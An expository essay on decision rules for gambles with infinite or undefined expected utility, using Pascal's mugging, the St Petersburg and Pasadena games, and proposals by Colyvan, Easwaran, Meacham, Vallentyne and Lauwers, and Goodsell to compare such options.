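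Sempere still thinks B is preferable. He suggests extending the rule so that the agent can ignore a finite number of comparisons that favor A, provided that they involve only finite expected value and the whole gamble has infinite expected value. This would support his verdict, but it is a much stronger principle than dominance. The prize of 100 gives A a lead of 49 units of expected utility on the first flip, and B makes up half a unit on each later flip. B doesn't catch up until flip 99 and isn't ahead until flip 100, which the players have a chance of about 1.6 × 10^-30 of reaching.

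If we replace the 100 units with 10^30, there are still only finitely many comparisons that favour A, and they still involve a finite amount of expected value. Under Sempere's extension, the agent would therefore give up a 1/2 chance of 10^30 units for prizes that make up the difference only after about 10^30 flips. Someone who finds the mugger's offer suspicious should find this at least as suspicious. It may be the right verdict for an agent with unbounded utility, but she can't defend it by saying that B is at least as likely as A to reach every level.

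### The tests applied to the mugger's offer

In the running example, paying is better if the mugger would deliver and refusing is better if he wouldn't. Neither option statewise dominates the other, and the thresholds don't settle the matter:

| Chance of ending with at least | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| −1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| 0 units | 10^-20 | 1 |
| 10^30 − 1 units | 10^-20 | 0 |

Paying raises the agent's chance of a vast gain from zero to 10^-20, but it also raises her chance of losing 1 unit from zero to almost 1. So neither option stochastically dominates the other.

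This holds however likely the mugger is to keep his promise. If he kept his promises 99.9 per cent of the time, the agent would still have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing her unit, so paying still wouldn't dominate refusing. An option that can leave her worse off than the status quo never dominates one that guarantees the status quo. By the same reasoning, refusing never dominates an option that has some chance of leaving her better off.

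Dominance therefore doesn't distinguish a mugging from an excellent investment. Tarsney notes that, without further assumptions, it doesn't require anyone to save 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 rather than 10 lives with probability 0.51. A commenter on *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems*, a post about Tarsney's paper, points out that a sure loss of 10 units doesn't dominate a gamble with a 1/2 chance of losing 10^20 units and otherwise no loss, because only the gamble offers any chance of losing nothing. The commenter thinks the gamble is plainly irrational, and that seems right.

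Another comment on the same post explains why dominance gives so few verdicts. One option stochastically dominates another only if every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more units to fewer would choose it, however much or little they care about additional units. Someone who values each unit equally pays the mugger, but someone whose concern levels off refuses. If she values x units at arctan(x), which never exceeds about 1.57, paying is worth about −0.79 to her and refusing is worth 0. Both people rank the outcomes the same way, so a test that uses only that ranking can't decide between paying and refusing.

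An agent who follows Sempere's proposal doesn't get as far as these tests in the mugging, because expected utility already tells her to pay.

### Adding the same gamble to both options

Now suppose the agent will also receive the prize from a St Petersburg gamble, whether or not she pays the mugger, and that the coin tosses are independent of him. Her expected utility is now infinite either way, so it can't rank her two options, and she turns to the backup rule.

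Statewise dominance fails as before. In each state the St Petersburg prize adds the same amount to both options, so paying is still 1 unit worse if the mugger wouldn't deliver and 10^30 − 1 units better if he would. The threshold probabilities do change:

| Chance of ending with at least | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | about 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 units | about 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 10^30 units | about 10^-20 | about 1.6 × 10^-30 |

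If she refuses, she is sure of at least 2 units. If she pays, she will almost certainly need a prize of at least 4 to have 2 left, since a prize of 2 leaves her with 1. Paying is about six billion times as likely to bring her at least 10^30 units, because without the mugger's reward she would need a run of 99 tails. Neither option dominates, and the backup gives no verdict. (Some other kinds of shared uncertainty can make one option dominate, but this gamble has a lowest prize, and the certainty of receiving it protects refusing.)

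This is awkward for Sempere's proposal, because adding the St Petersburg prize takes the agent from a clear instruction to pay to no instruction at all, even though the prize makes no difference to what she gains or loses by paying. The same problem arises outside mugging cases. The walker in the earlier example takes an umbrella because it is worth 5 units for certain, while leaving it at home has a 0.4 chance of being worth 10. Neither option dominates the other. If he has some remote chance of winning a St Petersburg prize whatever he does, both expectations become infinite, and he no longer has a reason to take the umbrella. Such chances are hard to rule out entirely, so an agent who relies on the backup could lose most of the ordinary advice that made expected utility worth keeping.

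The agent could subtract whatever the two options have in common and compare what is left. This is sensible, but it requires more than dominance reasoning, because she then has to weigh a likely loss of 1 unit against an unlikely gain of 10^30 units.

### Schlesinger's tie-break

Schlesinger's tie-break for Pascal's wager favours the act more likely to bring the infinite good. It agrees with stochastic dominance when two acts differ only in their chance of salvation, but also ranks some acts that dominance does not.

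Stochastic dominance and Schlesinger's rule can give different results when the finite outcomes differ. Suppose an evening spent thinking about God gives someone a 0.1 chance of salvation and is otherwise worth nothing to her, while an evening at the pub gives her a 0.01 chance of salvation and is otherwise worth 5 units. The pub guarantees her at least 5 units, and thinking about God gives her only a 0.1 chance of doing that well. Neither evening dominates the other, but Schlesinger's rule favors thinking about God because it is more likely to bring salvation.

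She may well be right to stay in. If salvation is infinitely good, 5 units look like a poor reason to give up a 0.09 chance of it. But this reasoning assumes that no finite benefit can make up for even the slightest reduction in the chance of the infinite good. Someone who accepts that premise faces a new kind of swamping. If she thinks that giving money to a mugger lowers her chance of salvation by one part in 10^40, she must refuse him even if he is almost certain to deliver 10^30 units. She must also pay a mugger who offers nothing if she thinks that paying him raises her chance by the same amount.

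Hájek and Jackson also object that the rule makes it unclear what the agent is choosing between. Pascal gave her two options, to wager for God or not. If she has to maximise her probability of wagering, her options might instead be trying to wager, intending to wager or something else, and the argument is no longer as simple as Pascal's.

The rule still isn't a dominance rule when an agent whose possible outcomes are all finite adapts it to chances of a St Petersburg gamble. In the earlier choice between a 10^-30 chance of the standard game and a 10^-31 chance of one with prizes 1,000 times as large, the first option is more likely to yield at least 2 units, but the second is about 100 times as likely to yield at least 2,000, so neither dominates the other.

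## Comparing running totals up to a cutoff

When two options include the same St Petersburg gamble, an agent can cancel it out by subtracting one option from the other before adding anything up. Several decision theorists have built rules on this idea. Some of these rules also involve adding up the differences in stages, starting with a finite part of the possibilities and extending it, so they can rank options even when the full sum doesn't exist.

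### Subtracting before summing

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed *relative expectation theory*. An agent who follows it takes the difference in utility between two options in each state, multiplies it by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

REU(A, B) = Σ P(s) · (u(A, s) − u(B, s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. A is at least as good as B if and only if REU(A, B) is zero or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule agrees with expected utility when there are finitely many states, and that it also agrees with statewise dominance. The Petrograd game, for example, pays 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game in every state, so its relative expectation is 1.

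The rule also ranks some options that neither dominance test can rank. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, consider a game that pays 1.8 units if the first heads comes on flip one, and 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game if it comes later. The St Petersburg game pays 0.2 more on flip one, so the new game doesn't dominate. But its relative expectation over the St Petersburg game is

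(1/2 × −0.2) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 1) + … = −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4.

When Vallentyne and Lauwers call the new game 0.4 units better than the St Petersburg game, they mean only that it would be worth giving up 0.4 units to trade the St Petersburg game for it. Both games are infinitely valuable, but the comparison doesn't require adding 0.4 to infinity.

Now take the agent who will receive a St Petersburg prize whether or not she pays the mugger. Her state has two parts: whether the mugger would deliver, and which flip first lands heads. Whatever the flip, the prize is the same for both options and cancels. Only the original offer remains, so

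REU(pay, refuse) = 10^-20 × (10^30 − 1) − (1 − 10^-20) × 1 = 10^10 − 1.

She should pay, and paying is better by exactly the margin that expected utility gave before the St Petersburg prize was added. If the walker has the same remote chance of a St Petersburg prize with or without his umbrella, that chance cancels too, and taking the umbrella is still better by 1 unit. This is a large improvement on falling back on dominance, which gives neither verdict. But because the same subtraction restores the case for paying the mugger, the stalemate no longer provides a reason to refuse.

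Relative expectation theory still leaves many options unranked. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, accept that it doesn't solve all the problems it was meant to solve. For example, if the Petrograd and St Petersburg games use separate coins, the Petrograd game pays vastly more in some states and vastly less in others. The positive and negative probability-weighted differences each sum to infinity, so the relative expectation is undefined. Colyvan and Hájek suggested pairing states with equal probabilities. Meacham objects that this stops working if one of the coins is very slightly biased, although such a small bias should hardly affect what the agent ought to do.

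### Cutting off by size of utility

Subtracting one option's utilities from the other's doesn't help when one option is to do nothing. The difference in utility between playing a game and doing nothing is the game's own utility, so if the game's expectation is undefined, its expectation relative to doing nothing is also undefined.

Kenny Easwaran proposed a way of evaluating some of these games in 2014. The agent first ignores every outcome whose utility is above n or below −n, and adds up the rest:

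EU_n(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A, s), over the states in which |u(A, s)| ≤ n.

She then raises n. If the totals approach some number, that number is the option's *principal value*. For the Pasadena game, the total is 0.5 when the cutoff is 2, about 0.58 when it is 4 and about 0.62 when it is 11, and it approaches 0.69 as the cutoff rises. Playing is therefore better than doing nothing. Each prize enters the total when the cutoff reaches its size, so rearranging the sum doesn't change the answer.

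The following game shows why Easwaran needed one restriction. It pays 2^k or −2^k units, each with probability 1/2^k, for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Gains and losses of the same size enter the total together, so the total is 0 at every cutoff. Now add 1 unit to every outcome. The game should be worth 1 unit more, but the outcomes no longer enter in pairs. A cutoff at 16, for example, includes the loss of 15 but excludes the gain of 17. As the cutoff rises, the total keeps swinging between about 0 and about 1, so the principal value no longer exists.

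The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so a choice shouldn't depend on it. Easwaran therefore required an option to have *stable tails*, a condition on how fast the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink. If an option has stable tails, adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to its principal value. The Pasadena game meets this condition, but the symmetric game above doesn't.

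Easwaran's earlier *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) suggests a reason, based on repeated play, for an agent to care about totals cut off in this way. A game has a *weak expectation* of v if, for any margin of error, the probability that the average payout falls within that margin of v approaches 1 as the number of plays increases. The Pasadena game's weak expectation is also about 0.69. Someone who pays slightly more than that for each play will almost certainly have a net loss after enough plays.

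Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. This objection is serious for an agent facing the mugger, because she has only one offer and would need far more than 10^20 of them before her average gain was likely to be close to 10^10 units. According to Meacham, Easwaran remained agnostic about principal values because he lacked a principled argument for them.

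### Totals that never settle

Principal values can't rank two St Petersburg games, since the totals for both rise without limit. Vallentyne and Lauwers subtract one option from the other in each state, as Colyvan does, and then take the weak expectation of the difference. They cut off the largest differences and find the limit of the remaining total as the cutoff rises. They also require that the chance of a difference larger than x shrinks faster than 1/x.

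They go further by allowing the value of a difference to be a range. In a game that Meacham adapts from one of theirs, the prize for a first heads on flip n has size 2^n/n. The prizes are gains until another gain would push the running total above 2, then losses until another loss would take it below 1, then gains again, and so on. After successive flips, the running total is

1, 1.5, 1.83, 1.58, 1.38, 1.22, 1.07, 1.20, …

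The running total never settles on a number, so the game has neither a principal value nor a weak expectation. But the total stays in the range from 1 to 2, so it would be odd to conclude that the game is no better than nothing. Vallentyne and Lauwers would count it as 1 to 2 units better. A St Petersburg gamble with this game's prize added would likewise count as 1 to 2 units better than the gamble alone, if the same coin flips determine both outcomes.

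Vallentyne and Lauwers subtract payoffs state by state, so their approach still has trouble with games that use separate coins. They discuss two St Petersburg games that pay the same prizes with the same probabilities but never pay in the same state. The first game pays 4 units in one state, and the second pays 4 in a different, equally probable state. The differences are 4, −4, 8, −8, 16, −16 and so on, and their possible value ranges from −∞ to ∞. Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that the games are incomparable rather than equally good, although they are tentative about the principle behind this verdict.

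Adding 1 unit to every outcome of one of the games makes it stochastically dominate the other. But the range still runs from −∞ to ∞, so the improved game isn't better on this account. This is a serious drawback of keeping track of states.

### Sorting outcomes before subtracting

Meacham's *difference minimizing theory* drops the states. The agent lays out each option's outcomes from worst to best along a line of length 1, as in the theorem about stochastic dominance. At each point x on the line, she subtracts one option's utility from the other's, and she adds up the differences:

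REU_dm(A, B) = ∫ (u_A(x) − u_B(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1,

where u_A(x) is the utility of the outcome of A at point x. Among all the ways of matching up the outcomes, this one makes the total difference between the options as small as possible, so the sum is less likely to be infinite in both directions.

If the St Petersburg and Petrograd games use separate coins, sorting pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 8 with 9 and so on. The Petrograd payoff is 1 unit higher in every pair, so the Petrograd game is better by 1 unit, just as when the games share a coin. More generally, an option that stochastically dominates another always ranks above it.

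Sorting also works when the agent's choice affects the probabilities of the states, which relative expectation theory can't handle. In Meacham's example, you can bet 2 units or 1 unit that your friend Smith's next coin toss will land tails. If you make the big bet, Smith hears about it and helps you by tossing a coin that lands tails two-thirds of the time. If you make the small bet, he tosses a fair coin. The sorted comparison has three stretches:

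| Stretch of the line | Big bet | Small bet | Length × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | −2 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The big bet is better by 2/3 of a unit, which is also the difference in expected utility.

For harder cases, Meacham adds a cutoff, n. The agent leaves out any stretch where the difference is larger than n, adds up the rest, then repeats this with a larger n. If the totals are positive for every cutoff above some value, and the differences have stable tails, A is better than B and choosing B is impermissible. The totals needn't approach a particular number, so the game whose total stays between 1 and 2 is better than nothing on this rule too. A is also better if the totals rise to infinity, even if the tails aren't stable. If neither option is better on these tests, both are permissible.

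If the agent gets a St Petersburg prize whether or not they pay the mugger, the theory puts paying ahead by 10^10 − 1 units, as Colyvan's theory does. Sorting the outcomes changes which ones the agent compares, but it can't change the total if the differences between the options had a finite expectation before sorting.

Meacham's theory has an odd consequence. Suppose an agent is about to play the St Petersburg game, and someone offers her double or nothing on her winnings, decided by a fair coin flip. The original game stochastically dominates the game with this bet added, so she must turn the offer down. Yet if she waited to see her prize, she would be indifferent to the same offer, however much she had won.

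Meacham accepts this. He thinks replacing an outcome with an even chance of double or nothing is harmless only if the agent does it finitely many times. Repeating it without end can turn a sure gain of 1 unit into a sure gain of nothing, so even people who reject his theory need some such limit. This is a good reply to the general principle, but it doesn't make it any less strange for an agent to refuse an offer she knows she will soon regard as fair.

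It is also unclear how much these rules help outside invented games. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that many existing extensions of expected value theory can't compare the options people face in practice. He cites proposals by Colyvan, Easwaran and Meacham as examples of such extensions. He models a distant future in which life spreads to places so far apart that no single disaster can reach them all. Its total value might be hugely positive or hugely negative, and the probability of more extreme totals falls too slowly for the expected value to exist.

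If the agent gives this model any positive probability, every act has an undefined expectation, even choosing a breakfast cereal. Wilkinson thinks a stronger extension may be able to rank such acts. Part of the difficulty is technical, because Meacham, like Vallentyne and Lauwers, considers only options with a list of separate outcomes, whereas the total value in Wilkinson's model varies continuously.

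### Taking the most probable hypotheses first

*New Pascal's Mugging idea for potential solution*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that an agent add to her totals one hypothesis at a time, from most to least probable, and check which act is ahead as she goes. Its author hoped that the best act on the simplest hypothesis would stay ahead however many more hypotheses the agent considered.

The argument for this depends on duplicate universes. Suppose the mugger's story is a billion times less probable than the ordinary view of the world. For an agent who gives simpler hypotheses more probability, that is a penalty of about 30 bits. The same penalty applies to a hypothesis in which the world is just as it seems, except that there are R identical copies of it, where R is the largest number that 30 bits can specify. If that hypothesis is true, refusing the mugger saves the agent's money R times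 over, and R might be larger than the number of people he threatens.

Commenters replied that 30 bits can specify a huge number of copies only in a language with a compact notation for enormous numbers. In ordinary binary, they specify about a billion. The running example has the same problem. A probability of 10^-20 corresponds to about 66 bits, which in binary specify fewer than 10^20 copies, and saving 1 unit in each is worth far less than the mugger's 10^30. The author conceded that the argument might work only for hypotheses with more bits available.

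A commenter cited de Blanc's theorem that expectations don't converge. The author replied that the agent might still be able to rank her acts, and gave a toy model. The first hypothesis has probability 1/2, and each later one is half as probable as the one before. Act A pays 2 units on the first hypothesis, 20 on the second, 200 on the third and so on. Act B pays 1, 5, 25 and so on.

| Hypotheses counted | Running total for A | Running total for B |
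|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 31 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 156 | 12.69 |

Both totals go to infinity, but A is clearly better, since it yields more on every hypothesis. A commenter then asked how much the agent should give up to have A rather than B. A's lead grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds any amount she gives up. If she gives up 10^30 units, for example, A falls behind at first and takes the lead when she counts the 44th hypothesis. Yet she will regret the trade unless one of the hypotheses from the 31st onwards is true, which has a chance of about 1 in a billion.

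The author agreed that paying any price seems wrong and that the proposal doesn't solve this problem, but pointed out that it is a different problem from the original one. Without a price, A is better on every hypothesis, and with a price it isn't. That is correct, and it limits what the toy model can show. Statewise dominance already ranks A above B when there is no price. An agent needs a cutoff rule only when each option is better on some hypotheses, and those are the cases in which the commenter's question arises. (Another commenter objected that the ranking can flip if one shifts the terms of the sums against each other.)

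### A ladder of promises

Suppose a mugger asks for 1 unit and makes an endless series of promises. If the agent pays, she receives a reward of 4^n units with probability 10^-20 × 2^-n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at most one of the rewards arrives. Her chance of receiving anything at all is 10^-20, as in the running example. Each rung of the ladder is half as probable as the one below it but four times as valuable, so its contribution to the expectation is twice as large:

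10^-20 × 2^-n × 4^n = 10^-20 × 2^n.

After N rungs, the running advantage of paying is

10^-20 × (2^(N+1) − 2) − 1.

| Rungs counted | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | about −1 |
| 60 | −0.98 |
| 64 | −0.63 |
| 65 | −0.26 |
| 66 | 0.48 |
| 67 | 1.95 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10^10 |

Refusing has the higher running total through rung 65, and paying has the higher total from rung 66 onwards. If the ladder is the only gamble, expected utility can rank the two options, because paying has an expected utility of ∞ and refusing has 0. But if the agent will also receive a St Petersburg prize whatever she does, both options have infinite expected utility, so she needs a rule for comparing the running totals.

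If she requires the better option to lead at every cutoff, as the LessWrong author hoped it would, she can't rank the options on this ladder, because each leads at some cutoffs. If she requires it to lead only from some cutoff onwards, as Meacham does, she has to pay. Sempere's proposal to ignore finitely many unfavourable comparisons has the same effect. Her chance of receiving a reward from rung 66 or above is only about 3 × 10^-40, yet she should have refused if the mugger had stopped at rung 65.

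The stricter requirement fails in ordinary decisions, although it looks attractive here. Suppose insuring a house costs 1 unit, and a fire, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening, would cost an uninsured owner 200 units. The owner considers the more probable state first. If there is no fire, insurance leaves her 1 unit worse off, which contributes −0.99. If there is a fire, it leaves her 199 units better off, which contributes 1.99. Insurance is better by 1 unit overall but worse at the first cutoff. If she will also receive a St Petersburg prize either way, the strict rule gives her no reason to insure.

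The mugger's original offer has the same structure. The more probable state contributes almost −1 and the less probable one contributes about 10^10. So a rule that lets the agent insure her house because it asks only for an eventual lead also requires her to pay the mugger, unless it limits how improbable the decisive outcomes may be. None of the rules above has such a limit. If the mugger with the ladder raises his price from 1 unit to 10^30, paying takes the lead at rung 166 instead of rung 66, and an agent who needs only an eventual lead still has to pay.

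## Check what the rule assumes about the ranking of outcomes

The running totals for the ladder of promises start at the bottom rung and work upwards. An agent who uses a cutoff rule has to choose an order. Depending on the rule, she may also have to decide where to cut, which outcomes of one option to compare with which outcomes of the other, and what to do about outcomes she can't rank. These choices can change what she does even if her probabilities and utilities stay the same, so she should check which of them a verdict depends on before acting on it.

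### Listing the possibilities in a different order

In the Pasadena game, a first heads on flip n has probability 1/2^n and brings a gain or loss of 2^n/n units. It therefore contributes 1/n to the expectation if n is odd and −1/n if n is even. In the order of the flips, the contributions add up to

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Now count two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

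Each gain is twice the size of the loss right after it. Combining those two terms leaves

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + … ≈ 0.35,

which is half the original sum, although every gain and loss still appears exactly once. With four losses after each gain the total is 0. With five it is about −0.11, and an agent who relied on that total would rather do nothing than play.

This can happen because the gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The agent can approach any total she wants by adding gains until she passes it, then losses until she falls below it, then gains again, and so on. She never runs out of either, and the terms shrink towards zero, so the total converges to her target. If either the gains or the losses had a finite sum, the order wouldn't matter.

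One might conclude that two options with the same contributions in a different order are equally good. Meacham points out that this conflicts with statewise dominance. In his example, the contributions of two options in successive states are

…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and …, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, …

Both lists contain every whole number exactly once, yet the first option is better in every state. An agent who ignores order altogether therefore ignores that one option is sure to turn out better.

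### A mirror for the ladder of promises

Suppose refusing the mugger brings the same ladder of rewards as paying, with the same probabilities. This extends the many-muggers proposal to infinitely many rewards. The reward of 4^n units on rung n adds 10^-20 × 2^n to the expected value of each option, and paying still costs 1 unit.

| Order of listing | Advantage of paying after N steps | N = 66 | N = 100 |
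|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs of equal size | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mugger's rewards one step ahead | 10^-20 × 2^(N+1) − 1 | 0.48 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Mirror rewards one step ahead | −10^-20 × 2^(N+1) − 1 | −2.48 | −2.5 × 10^10 |

If the agent counts the rewards in pairs, they cancel, and refusing is better because paying has a cost. If she counts the mugger's rewards one step ahead of the mirror rewards, paying is better from step 66 onwards. If she counts the mirror rewards ahead instead, refusing is better by a growing margin.

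There is a good argument for pairing by size here: refusing offers the same chances of the same rewards as paying, without the cost, so it stochastically dominates. But this argument fails if the mugger takes the unit, then tosses a fair coin and hands back 3 units on heads. Paying now gives the agent a 1/2 chance of ending up with at least 2 units, while refusing still protects her from any loss, so neither option dominates. Paying comes out better by half a unit if the rewards are paired by equal size, but refusing eventually comes out better if the mirror rewards are one step ahead.

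"Size" can also mean more than one thing. If different conditions trigger the two sets of rewards in the offer without the coin, paying is ahead by 4^n − 1 in the state where the mugger would deliver 4^n units, and refusing is ahead by 4^n + 1 in the matching mirror state. An agent who ignores differences larger than 4^n counts the mugger's reward but not its mirror image, so her total includes one more of the mugger's rewards than of the mirror rewards. If she raises the cutoff by 1 unit, the two sides match again. As the cutoff rises, the advantage of paying keeps jumping between −1 and ever larger positive numbers. Many cutoff rules come with restrictions on tails that prevent agents from drawing conclusions from totals like these.

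If the agent orders outcomes by probability, the result depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. The ordering seems to help when each mirror reward is a single entry, because the two rewards in each pair are then equally probable and she can count them together. But suppose each mirror reward could come from either of two beings, with equal probability. If she lists the beings separately, each entry is half as probable, and so as probable as the reward on the mugger's next rung. She then counts the mugger's rewards one step earlier than the matching mirror rewards, so paying comes out ahead, even though her chances of receiving each reward haven't changed.

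Starting with the simplest hypotheses has a similar weakness, because a hypothesis may take more bits to describe in one language than in another. The author of *New Pascal’s Mugging idea for potential solution* replied that this objection would also rule out Solomonoff induction. This is a fair reply when the aim is prediction. Changing the language alters the length of any description by no more than a fixed number of bits, and enough evidence can make up for a fixed handicap. On the mirrored ladder, however, one bit is enough to change the verdict. If the agent's language needs an extra bit for each mirror reward, the mugger's rewards are one step ahead. (If she also bases her probabilities on length, the extra bit halves the chance of each mirror reward, which favours paying even more.)

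Ordering by size is the most defensible of the three orders, since matching equal rewards agrees with stochastic dominance where dominance applies. But an agent who orders by size still needs to specify what quantity she is measuring and where its zero point is.

### Where to cut, and the choice of zero and unit

A spinner sits one unit from an infinitely long wall and is equally likely to stop in any direction that faces the wall. The agent gains x units if the spinner points x units to the right of the nearest point on the wall, and loses x units if it points x units to the left. Her gains and losses follow a Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). Large results are likely enough that the probability-weighted gains add up to infinity, as do the losses.

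If the agent ignores everything beyond N units on either side, the total is 0 for every N, because the gains and losses match. If she ignores losses beyond N but counts gains up to 2N, the total is

∫ x / (π(1 + x²)) dx, from −N to 2N, = (1/2π) × ln((1 + 4N²)/(1 + N²)),

which approaches (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22, as N grows. Offered the game for 0.1 units, she would decline with even cutoffs and play with uneven ones.

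Uneven cutoffs are less arbitrary than they look, because they amount to using the same cutoff on both sides after measuring gains in larger units than losses. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) considers a game in which a fair coin decides whether the player wins or loses a St Petersburg prize. Gains of each size contribute 1/2 to the total, and losses of that size contribute −1/2. If the cutoff for gains is always ten doublings further out than the cutoff for losses, the total settles at 5. Goodsell shows that, with suitable cutoffs, an agent can rank this game above every sure outcome, below every sure outcome, or level with any one she chooses. None of these rankings violates stochastic dominance or departs from expected utility where it exists, so ruling out uneven cutoffs takes more than these usual principles.

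*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) proposes principles that exclude this freedom. Under these principles, adding the same amount to every outcome of two options doesn't change which is better, and neither does multiplying every outcome by the same positive number. Turning every gain into an equal loss and every loss into an equal gain reverses the ranking.

Goodsell's principles concern changes that give the agent different outcomes, so they go further than the familiar point that a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit. Changing the zero or unit is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which gives the same weather different numbers. The changes Goodsell considers are more like making every day ten degrees warmer. The principles are based on the idea that only the probabilities and the relative gaps between outcomes should matter when comparing options.

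Swapping the spinner game's gains and losses gives the same game back, so if it were better than nothing, it would also have to be worse than nothing. Goodsell assumes that the agent can rank any two options, so the game now has a definite value of exactly 0.

A similar argument covers the alternating game, whose results for successive flips are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on. Call it G. Half the time the player gets 2 units on the first flip. Otherwise, the rest of the game is G with every prize doubled and its sign reversed. Suppose G is better than a sure 1/2. By the symmetry principles, the doubled and reversed game is then worse than a sure −1. So G is worse than an even chance of 2 and −1, which is worth 1/2. This contradicts the supposition, and supposing that G is worse than 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. So G is worth 1/2. (Goodsell starts with a loss, which makes the value −1/2.)

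With the symmetry principles, a 10^-30 chance of the alternating game is worth only half of 10^-30 units. A remote chance that paying leads to the game therefore no longer keeps the agent from ranking paying against refusing, and the agent should pay for the reward the mugger offers.

The Pasadena game takes a little more work. Goodsell enlarges its losses until each is twice as large as the gain before it and half as likely. The new contributions are 1, −1, 1/3, −1/3 and so on, and the game turns out to be worth 0. Enlarging the losses costs the player

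1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + … = ln 2,

and this sum is the same in any order. The original game is therefore worth ln 2, which is the total in the order of the flips. The argument needs a continuity axiom as well, to the effect that if a series of options gets closer and closer to some option in expectation, their rankings carry over to it.

Goodsell proves that the symmetry principles are consistent with orthodox axioms but don't follow from them. The proof uses Zorn's lemma to show that a partial ranking extends to a complete one. The lemma establishes that the complete ranking exists but gives no procedure for finding it, so an agent can't use the proof to settle every hard case.

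An agent who completes a cutoff ranking in some other way may break the rescaling principle. Goodsell constructs two options whose running totals keep overtaking each other, and whichever option leads at any large cutoff t trails at 2t. The agent can choose a winner by giving some cutoffs priority over others, but for some pairs of this kind, the winner changes when every prize doubles.

### Matching states

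On the mirrored ladder, the agent's verdict can also depend on which states bring which rewards, even when the probabilities of each option's outcomes stay the same. If the same conditions trigger both sets of rewards, refusing brings 4^n units whenever paying would. Refusing is then 1 unit better in every state, so it is the better option under both statewise dominance and Colyvan's relative expectation theory. If different conditions trigger the two sets, neither option statewise dominates and the relative expectation is undefined, as it is for St Petersburg games with separate coins.

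Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2009 that an agent who subtracts options state by state can't always treat options with identical probabilities as equally good. Goodsell's version of the proof uses two coins. Someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads, on toss n, and then tosses a dime once. There are three games:

| Dime | Plain game | Heads game | Tails game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2^n | 2^(n+1) | 2 |
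| Tails | 2^n | 2 | 2^(n+1) |

Each game gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. By Stochasticism, which counts only the probabilities and prizes, all three are equally good. Suppose also that when two options are equally good, trading one for the other is worth nothing. Then trading the plain game for the heads game is worth nothing, and so is trading the tails game for the plain game. These trades are equally good, so the difference between them should be worth nothing too. But in every state that difference is

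(heads − plain) − (plain − tails) = heads + tails − 2 × plain = 2.

A sure gain of 2 units is worth something, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

Seidenfeld and colleagues respond by rejecting Stochasticism. The drawback is that an agent may have to treat two of these games differently just because the same prizes come from different tosses.

Meacham rejects the step from "neither trade is better or worse than nothing" to "the trades are equally good". If the consolation prize in the heads game is lowered from 2 units to 1, then on his theory trading the plain game for this version is still neither better nor worse than nothing, because the possible gains and losses are both too large to compare. But it is plainly a worse trade than the original one. If "neither better nor worse" meant "equally good", both trades would be as good as nothing and therefore as good as each other.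 This answer seems convincing, provided that the agent can accept gaps in her ranking of options.

An agent who wants a complete ranking can instead deny that trades between equally good options are always worth nothing. On Goodsell's symmetry principles, the three games are equally good. The difference between the heads game and the plain game is itself a gamble, which yields 2^n if the dime lands heads and 2 − 2^n if it lands tails. Apart from an extra 2 units on tails, its gains and losses match, so it is worth 1 unit. An agent with nothing else at stake should therefore give up to 1 unit for it. If she already holds the plain game, she should give up nothing, because adding the gamble only turns the plain game into the equally good heads game.

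That is strange, but there are independent reasons to doubt that subtracting options always makes sense. Goodsell notes that someone may have the option to go swimming and the option to go shopping, but no option sure to be worth the sum of the two. Similarly, there may be no option sure to be worth the difference between two others. If no available act corresponds to "heads game minus plain game", it is less obvious that a theory of choice must value that difference consistently with the two games.

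### Outcomes the agent can't rank

The test for stochastic dominance assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, as she can when each outcome's utility is a real number. But suppose she can't rank a place at music school against a place at medical school, and still couldn't if a small grant were added to either. One option gives her the music place if a coin lands heads and the medical place if it lands tails. The other gives her both places on heads and neither on tails.

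| Chance of something at least as good as | One place for certain | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Neither place | 1 | 1 |
| The music place | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The medical place | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both places | 0 | 1/2 |

On the usual definition, "both or neither" dominates, because its chance is higher in the last row and no lower in any other. Yet it leaves her with nothing half the time, while the other option always gives her a place. No row shows this advantage, because neither a medical place nor a music place counts as at least as good as the other.

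She can repair the test by using sets of outcomes instead of single thresholds, where each set includes everything better than any of its members. The set "music, medicine or both" has probability 1 under the first option and 1/2 under "both or neither", so "both or neither" no longer dominates. If she can rank every outcome, these sets are the ordinary thresholds, and the repaired test gives the same results as the original.

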